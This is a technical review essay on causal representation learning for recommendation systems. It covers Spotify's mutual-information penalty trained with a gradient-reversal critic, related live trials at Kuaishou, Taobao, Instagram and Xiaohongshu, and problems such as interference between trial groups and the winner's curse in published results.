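Spotify's playlist ranker trains on tracks that an earlier ranker chose for particular listeners, but it has to score a much wider range of candidates. In *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) try to stop the ranker from relying on patterns that exist only because of those earlier choices. Suppose the old ranker mostly chose one record label's tracks for students, who rarely skip anything. A new ranker could learn that the label predicts few skips, and then score the label's tracks too highly for everyone else.

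Let T be the track, Y the response, and Z the recorded information about the user and context, which acts as the confounder. The track has a causal part C, which affects the response, and a non-causal part N, such as the label. The ranker turns the track into a vector g(T), called its representation. The method looks for the representation that maximises

J(g) = I( g(T); Y | Z ) − λ · I( g(T); Z ).

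I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term measures how much the representation adds to a prediction of the response when the user and context are already known. The second measures how much information it carries about the user and context, and λ sets the size of that penalty. The ranker still receives Z separately, so it can personalise its predictions.

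The theory makes two structural assumptions:

- Given C and Z, the response does not depend on N.
- N contains information about Z that C does not, so I(N; Z | C) > 0.

The proof compares a representation that keeps only C with one that keeps both parts. By the chain rule for mutual information,

- I(C, N; Y | Z) = I(C; Y | Z) + I(N; Y | C, Z)
- I(C, N; Z) = I(C; Z) + I(N; Z | C)

The first assumption makes the last term of the first line zero, so the two representations predict the response equally well. The second makes the last term of the second line positive, so keeping N increases the penalty. The causal representation therefore scores higher, by λ · I(N; Z | C). Felekis and colleagues also prove, more generally, that removing information that doesn't help predict the response, given Z, never lowers the score.

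The penalty also applies to the causal part. Genre affects whether people enjoy a track, but it also reveals who the listener is if the old ranker played jazz to jazz fans. Keeping all of C is provably better than compressing it as long as λ is below the lowest ratio of predictive information lost to penalty saved across all possible compressions.

In their Gaussian example, Z has variance 1, C = Z + noise, N = Z + noise and Y = C + Z + noise, where each noise term is independent with variance 1. C then carries 0.35 units of information about the response and 0.35 about Z. Adding N raises the information about Z to 0.55 and leaves the information about the response unchanged. With λ = 0.5, the scores are 0.17 for C alone and 0.07 for both. If λ is above 1, C has a negative score, which is lower than the zero scored by a representation that contains nothing about the track.

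If the response doesn't depend on N given C and Z, the best possible prediction from the track, user and context doesn't use N either. An ordinary ranker with enough capacity, and unlimited data covering every combination of track and user, would therefore learn to ignore the label without any penalty. The method helps only because real rankers learn imperfectly from incomplete data, and the proofs don't quantify the benefit.

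### Training with a critic

Mutual information is hard to calculate from a log, so Felekis and colleagues derive a lower bound on J that they can compute. Their experiments use a simpler procedure, which adds a second neural network, the critic, to an ordinary ranker:

1. The critic learns to tell which track representations and user representations come from the same log entry.
2. The ranker learns to predict responses in the usual way.
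3. The critic's training signal also passes to the track representation with its sign reversed, so the representation changes in ways that make the critic's task harder. This is called gradient reversal.

The service doesn't need the critic after training, so the method doesn't slow down recommendations.

A critic might fail because it is a poor critic, so its performance gives only a lower bound on the mutual information. The researchers therefore also tracked an upper bound. In a production run, the new model's upper bound was at most a fifth of the ordinary model's lower bound. If both bounds are valid, the new model reduced the mutual information at least fivefold, but the upper bound is guaranteed only for a perfect critic.

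The safe threshold for λ is unknown in practice. Felekis and colleagues recommend raising λ from zero and choosing the largest value that keeps accuracy on ordinary validation data within a set tolerance.

### Tests with known causes

The first test used a simulated linear model with ten track features, five of which affected the response. The researchers trained on 1,000 examples, then replaced the other five features with random values and measured how much the predictions changed. They ran this 2,000 times at each noise level. The new model's predictions hardly changed, unlike the ordinary model's, and the two models were about equally accurate.

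The second test was semi-synthetic. The researchers took real user and video features from KuaiRand, the dataset with randomly shown videos, and simulated the clicks. They gave each record a code from 1 to 16 that had no effect on clicks. In training, the code usually indicated how inclined the user was to click on anything. In the shifted test, the code was random, while the users, videos and clicks stayed the same. The results are averages over 100 runs.

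| Method | AUC, no shift | AUC, shifted | Recall@5, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.7249 | 0.6914 | 0.570 |
| DCCL | 0.7248 | 0.6912 | 0.570 |
| Inverse propensity with true probabilities | 0.7079 | 0.7078 | 0.585 |
| Training with random codes (oracle) | 0.7243 | 0.7243 | 0.588 |
| Spotify method | 0.7218 | 0.7212 | 0.585 |

The oracle randomises the misleading feature during training, which requires knowing which feature it is. Without this information, the Spotify method closes about 90% of the gap in AUC under shift between the ordinary model and the oracle. It loses 0.003 of AUC when there is no shift. Inverse propensity weighting also handles the shift, but its large weights make it less accurate overall. DCCL, an older method described below, doesn't help, but it was designed for changes in popularity, which this test doesn't include.

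The test satisfies the theory's assumptions by design. The code does not affect clicks, it carries information about the user, and there are no hidden confounders.

### The Spotify trial

The live trial compared Spotify's production ranker with a version of the same capacity trained with the new objective, among millions of users of a feature that generates personal playlists. The two had performed similarly on ordinary offline tests. The table shows the changes measured over two weeks.

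| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks streamed | +0.75% | +0.54% to +0.96% |
| Tracks skipped | −0.61% | −0.74% to −0.47% |
| Minutes played | +0.50% | +0.27% to +0.73% |

These changes are between four and nine standard errors from zero, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. Spotify had rebuilt its production ranker from scratch, and Felekis and colleagues say the new gains are of the same order of magnitude as that ranker's gains over its predecessor.

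They interpret similar offline results combined with better live results as a sign of robustness to shift. That is plausible, but the trial didn't isolate this cause. The penalty might have helped by preventing overfitting. It might also have loosened the link between tracks and their usual listeners, which could make playlists more varied. A third group, with a penalty unrelated to the listener, would help separate these explanations. Spotify could also check whether the gain is larger on tracks the old ranker rarely played to similar listeners than on tracks it often played to them, as it should be if robustness to shift is the reason.

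The researchers also write that the production data "almost surely" leave out some confounders, and the penalty can't remove a dependence that comes only from unrecorded variables. Randomisation makes the measured gain trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the ranker has learned the causal part of each track.

The trial didn't test manipulation either. The objective counts a fake stream in the training log as a real response, so there is no particular reason to expect it to resist fake accounts.

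### Earlier trials at Kuaishou and Taobao

DCCL comes from Kuaishou and, like DICE, separates users' interests from their tendency to follow the crowd. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangled Causal Embedding With Contrastive Learning For Recommender System*, assume that people watch popular videos mainly out of conformity and obscure ones mainly out of interest. They therefore add two training losses, each with a weight that depends on popularity. But in the published formula the weight is inside a logarithm:

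−log( weight × match ) = −log( weight ) − log( match ).

The weight only adds a constant, which can't affect what the model learns. If the code follows the formula, popularity matters only in the choice of comparison videos for the conformity loss.

DCCL still did well in tests. As the researchers cut the share of popular items in the test data from 60% to 30%, its lead over MACR, another causal method, grew from over 32% to over 93%. In a five-day live trial on Kuaishou, the share of showings that led to a sufficiently long view was 7.4% higher than with MACR, and the like rate was 41.8% higher. These gains aren't comparable with Spotify's much smaller ones, because all the models in the trial used basic matrix factorisation with only user and video identifiers, and the paper doesn't compare them with the app's production system.

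*Rec4Ad* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2023) deals with adverts on the shopping site Taobao, which mixes them with ordinary recommendations. Different systems choose the adverts and the recommendations, but shoppers generally can't tell the two kinds of item apart. Patterns that predict clicks on both are therefore more likely to reflect real interest. Rec4Ad uses gradient reversal, as Spotify does, to learn a representation that doesn't reveal which system chose the item. It learns a second representation for what is specific to each system, and uses both to predict clicks.

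This work offers better evidence about robustness, because the researchers also tested the model on 18.9 million showings of randomly chosen adverts. AUC rose from 0.6778 to 0.6805. Simply adding the recommendation data to the training set lowered AUC to 0.6724, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the gain. AUC rose by 0.0029 for the quarter of adverts that the old system had shown least often relative to their opportunities, and by 0.0016 for the quarter shown most often.

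The live trial ran from 1 to 7 July 2022, with 5% of traffic in each group. The click-through rate rose by 6.6% on the homepage and 3.0% on the page that follows a purchase. Revenue per thousand showings rose by 2.9% and 2.6%. For rarely shown adverts, the click-through rate rose by 12.6% and 3.6%. We would expect larger gains for these adverts if the method had reduced selection bias, but any method that learns better from sparse data could produce the same pattern.

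### Trials in 2025 and 2026

A second Spotify trial tests one part of a causal method on its own. In *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) wanted to avoid recommending items that users would play anyway. They used data from an experiment in which Spotify withholds some recommendations at random. Their model predicts how likely a user is to stream an item soon after seeing it recommended, and how likely they are to stream it within two days without the recommendation. The policy shows an item only if the first probability is high and the second is low. It doesn't subtract one from the other, because they cover different time windows and the difference wouldn't measure the recommendation's effect.

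Two groups in the trial used the same model, but only one applied the second condition, which cut the number of recommendations shown by 7.1%. Listening to recommended content changed by −0.37%, with a 95% interval from −0.86% to +0.21%, so any loss was probably below 1%. The size of the cut depends on the threshold Vlontzos and colleagues chose, so it doesn't support their inference that about 93% of the production model's recommendations already led to listening that wouldn't otherwise have happened. They also argue that causal training makes models generalise better, since it made the predicted probabilities more accurate. But they don't test the model under a known shift or report the live comparison between the new model and the production one.

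*Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a common causal correction on Instagram, where the feed's ranker adds up predictions of likes, shares, viewing time and other responses. A high predicted chance of a like may only mean that the viewer likes almost everything, so many debiasing methods remove the viewer's baseline and keep only the amount by which a post exceeds it. For each of six signals, the trial used four groups to compare a ranker without the signal, one with the raw prediction, one with only the excess, and one with both.

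For sharing outside Instagram, using the raw prediction raised sessions by 0.047%, using the excess raised them by 0.067%, and using both raised them by 0.088%. Across the six signals, using both gave the best estimate in 11 of 13 comparisons. The researchers didn't retune the other versions, which favours the combination. Chen and colleagues make no causal claim, but their result fits the earlier finding that a popularity adjustment works better when the service adds forecast popularity back in.

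They also show that gains can disappear. One viewing-time signal raised sessions by 0.066% at launch, but eight weeks later its effect was 0.009% and no longer statistically significant. They attribute the drop to changes in the rest of the ranker. The Spotify trial ran for only two weeks, so it can't show whether its gains would last beyond that.

Non-causal corrections can produce similar gains. *DADF* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) corrects Kuaishou's watch-time predictions for errors that a second model can predict, and states that it does not treat video length as the cause of those errors. In three live trials, the correction raised time spent per device by 0.649%, 0.235% and 0.199%. A gain of about half a per cent is therefore not in itself evidence that a model has learned causes. Much larger gains can also be hard to interpret. *USD* (2025) reports that correcting for misleading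 clicks and unseen items raised a measure of click-through by 35.4% and 14.5% in two sections of Taobao's homepage, but these gains may partly reflect a weak earlier model.

A live gain also can't show that a method's causal labels are correct. *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the social app Xiaohongshu has used since April 2025. It first labels reading a post as the cause of a later video view if the post and video are similar. But someone who loves camping might read a camping post and later watch a camping video without the post having caused the view. Such pairs can improve predictions even if the causal label is wrong.

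### When the two groups affect each other

A live trial can misjudge the effect of a full launch if both recommenders learn from the same data. Suppose the old recommender alone would produce 100 streams per user, and the new one alone would produce 105 because it discovers good new songs. During the trial, the old recommender also learns about these songs and reaches 103. The measured gain is then about 2 streams instead of 5.

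*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of this in a trial that assigned whole countries to one of two recommenders. The new recommender promoted recently published content. Among countries with the old one, those whose viewing overlapped more with that of countries with the new one also watched more of the recent content. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation isn't rigorous proof. Training each recommender only on its own users' data would prevent such leaks, but both would have less data, which would usually harm the one with the smaller group more.

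Creators can also respond to a full launch in ways that a small trial doesn't capture. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025) describe a thumbnail redesign that had no significant effect in trials, but gains followed its launch. They suggest that creators had adapted their images to the new format. They argue that small trials often favour the existing system, but their two examples rely on analyses after launch, which may also reflect other changes.

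This matters for Spotify's method because the gap between the log and the candidates comes from the old ranker's choices. After a full launch, the new ranker would increasingly train on its own choices. The gap could then shrink or grow, and so could the benefit of the penalty.

### Which results get published

Platforms have little reason to publish failed trials. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) found 272 papers from 2020 to 2024 that had an industry author and a method validated in a live trial. A collection like this can't show how often similar methods failed. In a rare report of failure, Chen and colleagues write that corrections for viewers' habits of liking, resharing and commenting have never produced a stable gain on Instagram.

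Selection also inflates published gains. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) explains that if a company uses the same trial to choose a winner and to measure its effect, the estimate tends to be too high. Suppose many changes each have a true effect of 0.1%, and each trial has a standard error of 0.1%. Only about 17% of the trials will find a significant gain, and their average estimate will be about 0.25%. The bias should be small for the first Spotify trial, whose estimates are many standard errors from zero. It could be serious for trials published without confidence intervals.

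Researchers can also choose among many measures. The six Instagram experiments produced 270 results, of which about 14 would look significant by chance. Chen and colleagues therefore judged each signal only on measures tied to its purpose. Most of the other papers don't say how the reported results were chosen.

Platform employees usually write these papers, and outsiders can't repeat the trials. Spotify funded the study by Felekis and colleagues, which omits some values for confidentiality. The published measures mostly track what platforms want, such as more listening, visits or revenue. Of the three results in the first Spotify trial, the fall in skips comes closest to showing that people preferred the new playlists. However, listeners also skip less when they leave music playing in the background.
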